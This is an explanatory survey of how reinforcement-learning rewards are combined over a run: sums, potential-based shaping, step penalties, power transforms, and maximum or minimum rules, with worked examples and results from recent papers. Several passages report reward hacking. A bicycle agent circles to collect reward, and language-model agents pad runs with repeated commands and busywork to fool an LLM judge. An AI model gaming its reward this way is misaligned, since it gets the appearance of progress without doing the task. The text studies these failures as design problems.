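A designer can give no reward for individual steps and instead grade the finished run. The sum then has a single term, so length alone doesn't increase the reward. The grade can be any function of the whole run, so this is close to Schwarz's proposal to assign utility to complete sequences. For example, a grade of 100 for Route B, plus an amount for minor work that grows towards 50, would rank Route B above every Route A and still reward small gains.

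The designer has to be able to judge complete runs, and training gets much less feedback. Suppose Route B takes 100 steps to reach, an untrained agent takes the right action 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. The agent succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and every attempt before the first success earns zero reward.

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained language models to fix software bugs and carry out tasks in a computer terminal. On one task, chosen as an illustration, the original model and two later versions all failed. Their identical final grades did not reflect their progress from completing 2 of 8 stages to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The next version solved the task.

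In a short training run that rewarded only outcomes, the model got better at fixing bugs for 15 updates, then fell back to roughly its starting level by the 20th. A model that also received rewards for stages and steps improved over all 30 updates. The two runs also differed in how training compared one step with another, so the extra rewards may not explain the whole gap.

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) separated these two factors. Its agents see a series of images one at a time, use tools to read or measure things in them, store notes, and answer a question after the images are gone. A task counts as complete only if the answer is right and all the required evidence supports it. When training adjusted whole runs, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 48.5% of tasks with standard rewards for the final answer and 54.0% with step rewards. When training adjusted individual actions,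 step rewards raised completion from 53.5% to 60.0%, but the final-answer version was a weak baseline there because it trained only the action that submitted the answer.

### Paying for changes in a score

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of what went wrong. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

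Klassen gives a small numerical version in which the bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns a total of 1. After 200 moves back and forth, the bicycle has earned as much as the reward for reaching the goal, and it can continue forever.

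The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds a bonus for each move from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ is 1, a forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 in total, which is the true penalty for two moves.

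Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If every end state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, so the bonuses shift the returns of all runs from the same start equally. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the best, and that no other kind of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

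Potentials preserve the original rewards' ranking, so if a designer adds them to Route A's 1 per step and Route B's 100 at the fork, Route A still wins from step 101. They help when the small rewards were only meant as hints, as in the bicycle task. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its estimates of each action's value. The bonuses therefore give the agent a head start without changing its objective. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. In practice, the designer has to guess, for instance from the distance to the goal.

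To change the ranking, the designer has to replace the reward of 1 per step with a reward equal to the change in a score. With the scores in the table and no discounting, Route A earns 1 when it begins and nothing afterwards, because its score stays at 1. The score has to stay at 100 when the agent goes back to minor work after Route B, or the agent loses 99, so the state must record that Route B has happened. The score also needs an upper limit. If a can-collecting robot's score is the number of cans in its bin, each can adds 1, and a thousand cans earn 1,000 again. Rewarding changes stops an agent from gaining reward by standing still or going in circles, but a long Route A may involve neither.

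### A graph of subgoals

Chen and colleagues use a capped score. Each task has a graph of subgoals, which the agent doesn't see. One subgoal might be to read the text in an image, another to store it in a note, and a third to retrieve the note later. Arrows connect each subgoal to its prerequisites, and all paths lead to the final answer. A subgoal counts as verified only while it and every subgoal it depends on pass their checks. If the agent corrupts a note, it loses credit for the note and for every subgoal that relied on it.

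The potential is the share of subgoals verified, from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a search that finds only some of the required notes. Each action's reward is the change in potential, minus the value of one average subgoal if the action was an error. Because the changes in potential telescope, the return is the final potential minus the penalties for errors. It reaches its maximum of 1 only if the agent completes the task without an error.

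Chen and colleagues prove that if a reward depends only on the potential before and after an action, it must be a difference of scores to avoid paying for loops. Let F(x, y) be the payment when the potential goes from x to y, and suppose that payments around every loop add up to zero. Write h(x) for F(0, x). The loop from 0 to x and back shows that F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 gives

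h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0,

so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x). Their own reward uses the simplest choice, h(x) = x.

The obvious alternative is a cumulative reward, which gives the agent a reward equal to the current potential at every step. A corollary compares two runs of T steps under this reward. In one, the agent uses the first step to verify everything except the answer, then holds that evidence and never answers. If the answer's share of the potential is α, this run earns T(1 − α). In the other, the agent makes steady progress and finishes on the last step, for a total of (T + 1)/2. The table uses ten equal subgoals, so α is 0.1.

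| Steps | Cumulative reward, never answering | Cumulative reward, finishing steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 28.8 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 50.5 |

The gap is [T(1 − 2α) − 1]/2, which grows with the length of the run. Rewarding changes gives the finished run a total of 1 and the other run 0.9 at every length, so the finished run always ranks first.

The example makes cumulative reward look somewhat worse than it is, because the agent that never answers also gathers its evidence much faster. An equally fast agent that answered on the second step would earn even more, provided the run continued and the agent kept receiving reward. But if answering ended the run, the agent would face the same kind of choice as between Routes A and B, either a reward of 1 once or 0.9 on every remaining step.

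Rewarding differences also limits the damage from a faulty scorer. Suppose the scorer overstates the potential by 0.05 at every step after the start. Over 32 steps, the cumulative return is too high by 1.6, which is more than the difference reward gives for completing the whole task. The difference return is too high by only 0.05, because the error raises the first difference and cancels out in the later ones.

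Chen and colleagues tested the two rewards by training versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in the reward for progress. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on a panel of 500 and on a separate set of 200.

| Reward for progress | 500 tasks | 200 separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Current potential at every step | 22.6 | 12.0 |
| None | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Change in potential | 25.8 | 15.5 |

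A reward for changes beat the cumulative reward by 3.2 percentage points on the larger panel (95% interval 1.0 to 5.6). The interval accounts for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs. The cumulative reward did slightly worse than no progress reward.

This doesn't test the corollary directly, because training adjusted each action according to its own immediate reward, not the total that followed. The cumulative reward could do harm even without being summed across steps. An action that achieves nothing while the agent holds some evidence still earns a positive reward, so training tends to make it more likely. Rewarding progress also didn't make runs longer. The larger model took 15.0 actions per task after training on changes in potential, compared with 15.8 before.

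### When the designer discounts the differences

Plain differences telescope exactly only if γ is 1. Suppose the score rises by δ on one step and falls back on the next. The discounted total is δ − γδ = δ(1 − γ), so the round trip now pays a little. Repeating it for ever earns

δ(1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = δ/(1 + γ).

With δ = 100 and γ = 0.99, one round trip earns 1 and repeating it forever earns about 50.3. Rising once and staying there earns 100, so an agent that can hold the higher score has no reason to cycle, but one that can't hold it does better by cycling than by making the trip once.

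The leak is a symptom of something more general. For an endless run with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, rearranging the terms gives

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … = (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …) − Φ₀.

The bracket on the right is the discounted cumulative reward. So for endless runs from the same start, rewarding discounted differences ranks trajectories exactly as rewarding the current score at every step does. The two methods differ when a run ends, because the differences stop, which has the same effect as holding the final score for ever, whereas the cumulative reward drops to zero. This is why differences still rank Route B higher if it ends with a score of 100.

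Ng and colleagues' formula removes the leak, because rising earns γδ and falling one step later loses δ, which is also γδ when discounted back to the start. But it can't be the only reward, because if the starting potential is zero, every endless run totals zero and the agent has no reason to prefer Route B. Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, faces this problem with an agent that edits mathematical summaries of the shape of data. Nasrin rewards each improvement when there is no discounting. With discounting, the simplest option is to give a reward only at the end, and a designer who wants feedback along the way can add potential-based bonuses.

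### Penalties without bonuses

A reward that is never positive can't accumulate into a large return. Wang and colleagues apply this idea to individual steps, and also reward whole runs and stages within them. A run earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. Each stage, such as reproducing a bug or checking a fix, adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful run and 0.2 in a failed one. A step's reward is never positive, and it becomes −1 or lower if the step breaks one of six rules, even in a successful run. The stage and step rewards apply only when all attempts at a problem fail or at least three-quarters succeed.

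The rules cover the kinds of padding that the team had seen:

- running the same command a third time in a row
- doing nothing or just waiting
- printing fixed text
- writing a script that only prints fixed text
- taking a step with no action before the end
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed

A language model judged some of the stages, and agents learned to satisfy it with busywork. A 30-update experiment compared training with and without the step penalties. The model trained with them fixed 56.0% of the bugs in a standard test, and the one trained without them fixed 49.4%. Without the penalties, the model made 18.7% more tool calls, and its repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the original model's level.

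Wang and colleagues never tested the penalties without the other rewards. Their training also averages reward over the steps in a stage, so extra steps couldn't raise a total. The model learned to add steps because they fooled the judge. The experiment therefore supports penalties as a defence against padding, whatever causes it, but provides little evidence about summation.

On the fork, a penalty-only signal gives Route A zero at best, so the outcome reward decides the ranking. But penalties can also add up, and an agent that expects many of them may do as little as possible, like the model that planned solutions and never carried them out. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the penalty for an error is as large as the reward for an average subgoal. Judged by the return, a subgoal that takes two failed attempts therefore isn't worth pursuing unless other subgoals depend on it.

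The designer also has to list the useless behaviours in advance, and a model can learn one that isn't on the list, as Cheng and colleagues' model did when it replaced exact repetition with near-synonyms. Route A's minor steps are mildly useful, so no rule against useless steps would apply to them. They get zero only because the designer chose not to reward them.

### A cost for every step

Subtracting a cost c from every reward moves the zero point, and at c = 1 each step of Route A earns nothing. But the agent also pays the cost on its way to Route B. If Route B takes T steps in all, its return is R − cT. Quitting at once earns about zero, so finishing is worthwhile only if c is below R/T. To keep an endless Route A from winning, c must also be at least ε. A suitable cost therefore has to satisfy

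ε ≤ c < R/T,

which is possible only if R is more than T times ε. This is easier to meet than the condition for discounting. With rewards of 100 and 1, a cost of 1 works for any journey shorter than 100 steps, while discounting failed from 37 steps onwards.

The range of workable penalties shrinks if success is uncertain. A 50-step attempt with a 20% chance of earning 100 earns 20 on average, so the per-step penalty has to stay below 0.4 for the attempt to be worth making. Each step of Route A then still earns at least 0.6, so a long enough Route A ends with the higher total.

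If the penalty per step is too large, the best policy is to end the run as quickly as possible. Suppose a courier earns 100 for delivering a parcel, needs 60 steps to do it, and loses 2 per step. Driving into a ditch also ends the run. Delivering the parcel returns 100 − 120 = −20, while driving into the ditch on the first step returns −2, so the ditch scores higher. The designer could add a penalty for the ditch, but it would have to be more than 18.

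An imitation learning experiment by Jena, Agrawal and Sycara offers some evidence that trained agents respond to this incentive. A constant negative reward was enough to get agents to the goal, because reaching it ended the run. In a task where failure also ends the run, the same reward would favour failing early. The experiment didn't include such a task, so it doesn't show that agents would choose to fail.

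To set the penalty properly, a designer needs to know how much reward a minor step earns, how long the excellent outcome takes to reach, and how likely it is.

### Raising rewards to a power

Squaring each reward moved Route A's crossover from step 101 to step 10,001. More generally, if the designer replaces each reward r with rᵖ, where p is greater than 1, Route A wins when nεᵖ exceeds Rᵖ, or

n > (R/ε)ᵖ.

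With rewards of 100 and 1, cubing each reward raises the threshold at which small gains match one excellent outcome to 1,000,000 steps. A long enough run of small gains still earns a higher total, whatever the power p. But a designer who knows the longest possible run can choose p so that the threshold is beyond it.

The designer can use the spectrum argument to check whether that power is reasonable. Suppose they think two steps at 90 are better than one at 100, and that each later trade that doubles the length for 10% less reward per step is also an improvement. Then 2 × 0.9ᵖ must exceed 1, so p must be below about 6.6. At p = 6.5, Route A needs more than 10¹³ steps to win, so the designer can accept each of those trades and still get Route B in any realistic task.

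The power also changes comparisons between short runs. At p = 3, one step at 100 ranks above seven steps at 50. The transform's effect depends on where zero is set. If the designer adds 10 to both rewards before squaring, they become 110 and 11, and Route A's threshold falls from 10,000 steps to 100. Negative rewards need separate treatment, because squaring turns the can-collecting robot's −3 for a flat battery into 9, nine times its reward for collecting a can.

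A high power also makes learning harder. At p = 3, the rewards for Routes A and B become 1 and 1,000,000, so a 0.1% error in the estimate of Route B's value is as large as the total reward for a thousand minor steps.

The agent also becomes much more willing to gamble, because it maximises the expected value of the transformed rewards. At p = 3, it prefers a 20% chance of 100 to a guaranteed 58. At p = 6.5, the power that seemed to satisfy the spectrum argument, it prefers a 10% chance of 100 to a guaranteed 70.

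## Replacing the sum: maximum, minimum and other rules

Raising rewards to a power only delays the step at which Route A overtakes Route B. To keep Route B ahead at every length, a designer can leave the rewards unchanged and replace the sum with another rule. The main test of any replacement is whether enough steps at ε ever beat one step at R. The table applies seven rules to the fork, with the plain sum for comparison.

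| Rule | Route A, 1,000 steps | Route B | Route B, then 999 minor steps | When a longer Route A beats Route B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,000 | 100 | 1,099 | From step 101 |
| Maximum | 1 | 100 | 100 | Never |
| Minimum | 1 | 100 | 1 | Never |
| Sum of the best 10 steps | 10 | 100 | 109 | Never |
| Median step | 1 | 100 | 1 | Never |
| Number of steps above 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Log-sum-exp | 7.9 | 100 | Barely above 100 | After about e⁹⁹ steps |
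| A free utility | Just under 100 | 100 | Just under 200 | Never |

Log-sum-exp raises e to the power of each reward, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the total. The median is a quantile, a reward level that a chosen share of the steps don't exceed. A free utility assigns a number directly to each whole trajectory. The free utility in the table is the earlier example of diminishing value, in which each minor step adds 99% as much as the one before.

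Apart from the sum, only log-sum-exp ever puts Route A first. It is an Archimedean rule, meaning that enough small gains can outweigh any excellent outcome, but here that would take about e⁹⁹ steps, or roughly 10⁴³, and no agent will run for that long.

These figures count only the steps an agent takes, as Tang and colleagues do. If steps after a route ends count as zeros, Route B's minimum and median both fall to 0, and an endless Route A beats it on both measures. The maximum, the best-ten sum and the count of steps above 50 are the same either way.

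### What each rule costs

If the return is the maximum reward in the trajectory, an agent that has already received a reward of 100 gains nothing from smaller rewards, or even from a second 100. Later penalties don't lower its return either. The can-collecting robot could then run its battery flat 999 times, at −3 each time, and its return would still be 100.

The maximum also gives an extreme answer to the spectrum argument. It ranks one step at 100 above two steps at 90, and above a million steps at 99.9. Superiority requires at least one level in the series where a single step outranks any number of steps at the next level down. Under the maximum, this happens at every level, however close together the levels are.

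The maximum also protects against long runs only if the scores are accurate. Suppose a faulty scorer has a 1% chance of scoring any minor step as 150. Each extra step adds another chance of a misreading, so Route A's expected maximum, which would never pass 100 with accurate scores, passes it at step 109. The sum does worse with the same scorer, since Route A's expected total passes 100 at step 41.

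The minimum has a different fault. Another step can lower it but can't raise it, so an agent that has taken Route B should stop. A single step at 2 ranks above a thousand steps of which one earns 1 and the rest earn 100. Like the per-episode mean, the minimum can rank a dominated sequence above the one that dominates it. It suits problems in which the weakest step decides the result, such as the mathematical solutions that Cheng and colleagues scored this way. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of routing data through a network, where the slowest link limits the whole path.

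The best-ten sum does well on the fork, because an agent that has taken Route B still gains from nine minor steps. In the spectrum argument, it favors the first four trades and rejects the rest. If each trade doubles the number of steps and cuts the reward per step by 10%, the scores run 100, 180, 324, 583, 656 and 590, then fall by 10% with every further trade, dropping below the original 100 at the 23rd run. The rule's weakness is that its result depends on how many steps the designer chooses to count. If the designer counted the best 101 steps instead of the best ten, Route A would win at step 101, as it does under the ordinary sum. Also, once an agent has ten steps at 100, a thousand more at 100 add nothing to its score.

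Tang and colleagues instead use "top-k" to mean the k-th largest reward. With k = 10, Route B does badly because it has only one step, and Route A ranks first from its tenth step onward.

Quantiles ignore how far rewards lie from the chosen level. If 51 of 100 steps earn 2 and the other 49 earn 100, the median is 2, so a run of 100 steps that each earn 3 ranks higher. Counting the steps above a threshold ignores distance too. With a threshold of 50, a reward of 51 counts as much as a reward of 100, and a reward of 49 doesn't count. The count is a sum in which the designer has set the reward for minor steps to zero. If the threshold were 0.5, Route A would win from its second step.

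Log-sum-exp also adds up steps, but it exponentiates each reward first and takes the logarithm of the total. When outcomes are certain, the logarithm doesn't change their order, so the rule ranks them as if the designer had applied a steep convex transform to each reward and added the results. Every extra step raises the total, even one with a reward of −3. The number of steps Route A needs to win also depends on the units of reward, which make no difference under a plain sum. Route A needs about 20,000 steps if the designer divides both rewards by 10, but only three if the designer divides them by 100.

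Some alternatives favour Route A even more than the sum does. One is the Sharpe ratio, often used by investors, which divides the mean reward by its standard deviation. If Route A's rewards alternate between 0.9 and 1.1, its ratio is 10. Route B followed by 999 minor steps scores only about 0.35, because the single large reward increases the standard deviation far more than the mean, which lowers the ratio.

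A free utility can avoid all these faults, because the designer can choose any ranking of trajectories that real numbers can express. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes such functions among the ways to state an objective, and scores a policy by the function's expected value. But the function is hard to write down. If ten things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible trajectories of 20 steps, so in practice the designer needs a formula. That formula may have a fault that nobody notices.

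### Working out a maximum step by step

Standard training algorithms compute a discounted sum recursively, as the next reward plus γ times the discounted sum of the rewards after it. Tang and colleagues show that many other rules for combining rewards have a similar recursion. Each rule needs a starting value, an update for each reward and sometimes a final calculation.

For a discounted maximum, the starting value is minus infinity, and the update replaces m, the value of the rest of the run, with the larger of the step's reward r and γm. For log-sum-exp, the update is log(eʳ + eᵐ). For the k-th largest reward, the algorithm keeps a list of the k largest rewards and reports the smallest of them. Adding up the list instead gives the best-k sum.

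The discount in the maximum ensures that the value equation has only one solution. Suppose an agent can wait in some state forever at zero reward. Without discounting, the value v of waiting has to satisfy v = max(0, v), which is true of every non-negative number, so a wrong first guess could persist through any amount of training. With γ = 0.99, the equation becomes v = max(0, 0.99v), and only v = 0 satisfies it.

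Discounting the maximum brings back a penalty on delay, but a much milder one than under the sum. If Route B's 100 comes after T steps of travel, its discounted maximum is 100γᵀ, while Route A's is 1 from the first step. At γ = 0.99, Route B scores higher on journeys of up to 458 steps, compared with at most 36 under the discounted sum.

A discounted minimum gives the agent a reason to stop early, even if every step is equally good. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so the longer a run of identical positive rewards lasts, the lower its minimum.

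### When the next reward is uncertain

The recursion for the maximum can give the wrong expected value when rewards are random. Suppose an agent has already received 5, and the next reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance. The larger reward will be 5 or 10, so the expected maximum is 7.5. But if the agent averages the next reward first, it gets 5, and the maximum of 5 and 5 is only 5. Sums don't have this problem, because adding 5 before or after averaging gives the same answer.

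*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) traces this mistake to the first paper on maximum-reward learning, in 2006, which swapped the order of the maximum and the average. A 2020 paper corrected the error, but its method still gave the true expected maximum only when nothing was random.

Averaging rewards before taking the maximum can lead to the wrong choice. In Veviurko and colleagues' example, the agent receives 6 and then chooses between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first gives 12 or 0, and the second gives 9 or 7. Counting the 6 already received, the expected maximum is 9 for the first gamble and 8 for the second, so the agent should take the first. An agent that averages first values the gambles at 6 and 8 and takes the second.

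If the agent had reached the same point without collecting any reward, the second gamble would be better. The right action therefore depends on the largest reward so far as well as on the current state. Veviurko and colleagues store that reward as part of the state. With discounting, they divide the stored number by γ at every step, because a later reward has to be larger to exceed it. At γ = 0.99, a stored 6 becomes about 16.4 after 100 steps. They prove that, with this number included in the state, each update shrinks errors by a factor of γ, as in ordinary discounted learning.

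This dependence on the past also makes the agent more willing to take risks after a success. An agent that has already received a reward of 100 would accept a gamble with a 1% chance of 200 and a 99% chance of −1,000, because the loss can't reduce its maximum.

Nägele and colleagues give a more general method. They replace each step's reward with the amount by which that step changes the value of the run so far. Bowling and colleagues used the same replacement to show that any utility over trajectories can be written as a sum, and noted that it might require unlimited memory. Many rules need only a little memory, though. Under the maximum, the agent only has to remember the highest reward so far, and the new reward is zero unless a step exceeds it. Rewards of 1, 1, 100 and 1 become 1, 0, 99 and 0. Under the minimum, rewards of 100 and 1 become 100 and −99.

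These modified rewards add up to the maximum or minimum of the original rewards, so an algorithm designed for sums can train the agent without changes, and its existing guarantees still hold. Summing the ten best rewards requires storing ten numbers, while finding an exact median requires a count for every reward level the agent has encountered, which can be a long list.

To maximize the expected minimum reward, an agent may need to remember earlier rewards. In another of Nägele and colleagues' examples, the first reward is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. After a 1, the gamble gives an expected minimum of 0.7 and the certain 0 gives a minimum of 0, so the agent should gamble. After a −1, the gamble gives −1.1 and the certain 0 gives −1, so the agent should refuse the gamble. An agent that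 can't remember the first reward has to do the same thing in both cases.

A third version stores the total reward so far, which Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call the agent's stock in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their agent also learns the whole distribution of possible future totals instead of just the average. Using both, it can pursue goals such as raising the average of its worst outcomes, keeping a total close to a target, or meeting a constraint.

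A single stock wouldn't help with the fork, because a hundred minor steps and one excellent outcome both leave it at 100. But Ávila Pires and colleagues allow rewards with several components, each with its own stock. A designer could use one stock to count minor steps, a, and another to count excellent outcomes, b, and then maximise the expected value of

100b + 100(1 − 0.99ᵃ).

This is the free utility from the table. The agent needs two counters to pursue it, and no list of everything it has done.

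### How the rules performed in training

Veviurko and colleagues tested the maximum on goal-reaching tasks. In one, the agent steers a ball through a maze for 1,000 steps. Reaching the goal earns 1, and cells along the way earn smaller rewards that increase towards the goal. The researchers placed these smaller rewards on every cell, or on every second, third or fourth cell. Agents trained on the maximum learned to reach the goal at every spacing. Agents trained on the discounted sum tended to settle on worse behaviour at the wider spacings, even though the researchers had tuned the rewards for those agents.

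Agents of both kinds soon learned to stay in a rewarded cell. The ball can also stay at the goal, so the sum, like the maximum, ranked reaching the goal first. The experiment therefore shows that the maximum made the goal easier to learn, but not that it corrected a bad ranking. Veviurko and colleagues offer two explanations for the easier learning. The maximum at the goal equals the immediate reward, so the agent can learn it without waiting for other estimates to settle. The agent also remembers its best reward, so it loses nothing by leaving a rewarded cell to explore.

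The method that stores the best reward still solved the maze when random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own, but the 2020 method, which doesn't store it, was highly inconsistent. The team also tested the maximum on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target. The agent trained on the maximum learned both tasks, while the same algorithm trained on the sum failed at both. Earlier work had found these tasks too hard for standard methods without special additions, and the team didn't compare the maximum with those additions.

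The maximum did much worse in Tang and colleagues' experiments with Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently. They trained agents on five rules and averaged the results over four training runs.

| Rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Balanced descent and a smooth landing |
| Discounted maximum | Aggressive thrusting, with more hard landings and failures |
| Minimum | Cautious descent with few sudden changes of thrust |
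| Discounted sum plus maximum | Much like the sum, slightly more aggressive |
| Discounted sum minus variance | Stayed in the air until the mission ended |

Veviurko and colleagues' method requires the goal to have the highest reward and better states to have higher rewards than worse ones. Rewards designed to be summed may not meet these conditions, and the agent can then pursue a high reward from something other than reaching the goal. So switching from the sum to the maximum often means redesigning the rewards.

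The last two rules can also be applied to the fork. Without discounting, adding the maximum to the sum only delays Route A's win from step 101 to step 200. Subtracting the variance from the sum penalizes an excellent outcome. Over ten steps, Route A scores 10, while Route B followed by nine minor steps scores 109 − 882 = −773. The lander stayed in the air for a similar reason, since landing brings a large reward and crashing a large penalty, and either one increases the variance.

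Nägele and colleagues used the maximum for only one part of the lander's objective. They kept the usual sum of rewards and subtracted a penalty proportional to the craft's highest speed during the flight. For comparison, they trained other agents with a penalty on the square of the speed at every step. They tried several penalty sizes and trained five agents at each. The agents with the penalty on top speed consistently achieved a better trade-off between low top speed and the original rewards. The maximum did fairly well here, but the comparison favours it because the agents were also judged on top speed.

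Both teams also trained agents to invest in stock-market sectors and compared methods for maximising the Sharpe ratio. Nägele and colleagues' agents reached a ratio of 13.33 in the training years, compared with 10.51 for a standard method that adds up per-step approximations. In later test years the two were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.53, so the gain came from overfitting. Tang and colleagues reported test ratios of 1.12 for their recursive method, 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for the standard one. But each figure averages five training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1.2, which is too much variation to tell which method is better.

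Ávila Pires and colleagues tested their agent on small gridworlds and on the video game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could reach various specific final scores, which the researchers set by changing the agent's starting stock. Aiming for a particular total is another way to limit small gains, because the agent has no reason to keep collecting points after reaching it, but the agent would also stop collecting excellent outcomes.

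### Curving each step, the total or the average

A designer who keeps a sum in the objective still has to decide where to apply any non-linear function. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places: each step's reward before adding, the total of each run, and the average total over many runs. With a single reward and a function that always increases, applying the function to the average doesn't change the ranking, because a higher average stays higher. As with the square roots earlier, applying it to each step's reward can reorder runs even when their outcomes are certain, while applying it to each run's total matters only when outcomes are uncertain.

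With several rewards, all three can matter. Mertens and colleagues imagine a company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks every day for 30 days. A worker's dose depends on the task and the worker's skill. Harm rises steeply around a daily dose of 25 and a monthly dose of 400. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, well below the daily threshold, but doing that task for all 30 days brings the total to about 525, well above the monthly one.

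| Where the harm function applies | What the trained policy did |
|---|---|
| Each day's dose | Kept workers on the tasks that matched their skill |
| Each month's total | Rotated workers to keep all three near the monthly limit, sometimes exceeding the daily one |
| The average monthly total | Protected the two most skilled workers and gave up on the third |
| All three | Gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often |

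In this example, small amounts add up, so a company that looked only at each worker's highest daily dose would miss the harm from many moderate ones. A plain sum, in turn, misses the difference between a hundred minor steps and one excellent outcome. Mertens and colleagues argue that real problems often need several of these measures at once. Their evidence is only illustrative, with three training runs per method on one invented problem. They also used a different algorithm for each row, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms.

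Some objectives score how often an agent visits each state and takes each action, instead of assigning values to individual trajectories. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) considers any differentiable function of these frequencies. In its simplest example, there is one state with two actions, and the goal is to use both equally, so the best policy chooses at random. A free utility over trajectories can't express a strict preference for mixing Routes A and B, because the mixture's expected value always lies between the values of the two routes.

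But visit frequencies also leave out how visits are distributed across runs. If half of a courier's runs contain two deliveries and half contain none, the average number of deliveries per run is the same as when every run contains one. The expected maximum is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. To express a preference about single runs, the designer would again have to add memory to the state. Bagatella and colleagues train a large family of policies in advance and then search it for one that suits a new objective. They prove that, with perfect training, the family contains a policy as close to the best as one likes, but not that the search will find it.

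### Learning from one grade per run

So far the agent has seen the reward for every step, but often a dataset records only a result for the whole run, such as whether a proof was accepted or a patient recovered. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how many recorded runs an algorithm needs when it has only these results.

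If the grade is the sum of the hidden step rewards, learning is slower but manageable. To get within δ of the best return, the number of runs has to grow roughly as H⁴/δ², where H is the number of steps. The earlier lower bound with a reward at every step was H³/δ², and Ren and Xie prove that the extra factor of H is unavoidable. For a task of 100 steps, one grade per run can therefore require on the order of 100 times as many runs as a reward at every step would. Comparing pairs of runs instead of grading each one gives the same dependence on H.

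Other rules can make learning practically impossible. Ren and Xie consider a grade of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, which is the minimum when each step's reward is 0 or 1. An example is a lock with two buttons that opens only after H correct presses. In recordings of many random attempts, each button appears at each position about half the time, but almost every attempt gets a grade of 0, which doesn't show which presses were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm needs at least about 2^(H−2) recorded attempts to come within 1/8 of the best possible success rate, or about 275 billion for 40 presses.

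The same lock would be easy if the grade counted correct presses. If two ten-press locks have codes that are opposite at every press, 772 of the 1,024 possible sequences get different grades on the two locks when correct presses are counted, compared with only 2 under the all-or-nothing grade.

Ren and Xie also identify rules for which the number of runs grows only polynomially with H. One condition is that the grades preserve enough information about the step rewards, which the all-or-nothing grade doesn't. Another is that the value of a run has the form a(u)v + b(u), where u is the current reward and v is the value of the rest. The sum has this form, with a(u) = 1 and b(u) = u. An agent can safely average v before combining it with u exactly when the value has this form. The maximum and minimum don't have it when rewards can take any value, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, but efficient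 learning may still be possible.

Recording a reward for each step removes the first difficulty, since a handful of attempts would reveal the lock's code. A designer who wants to train on the minimum from stored runs should therefore keep the score for each step, not only whether each run passed.
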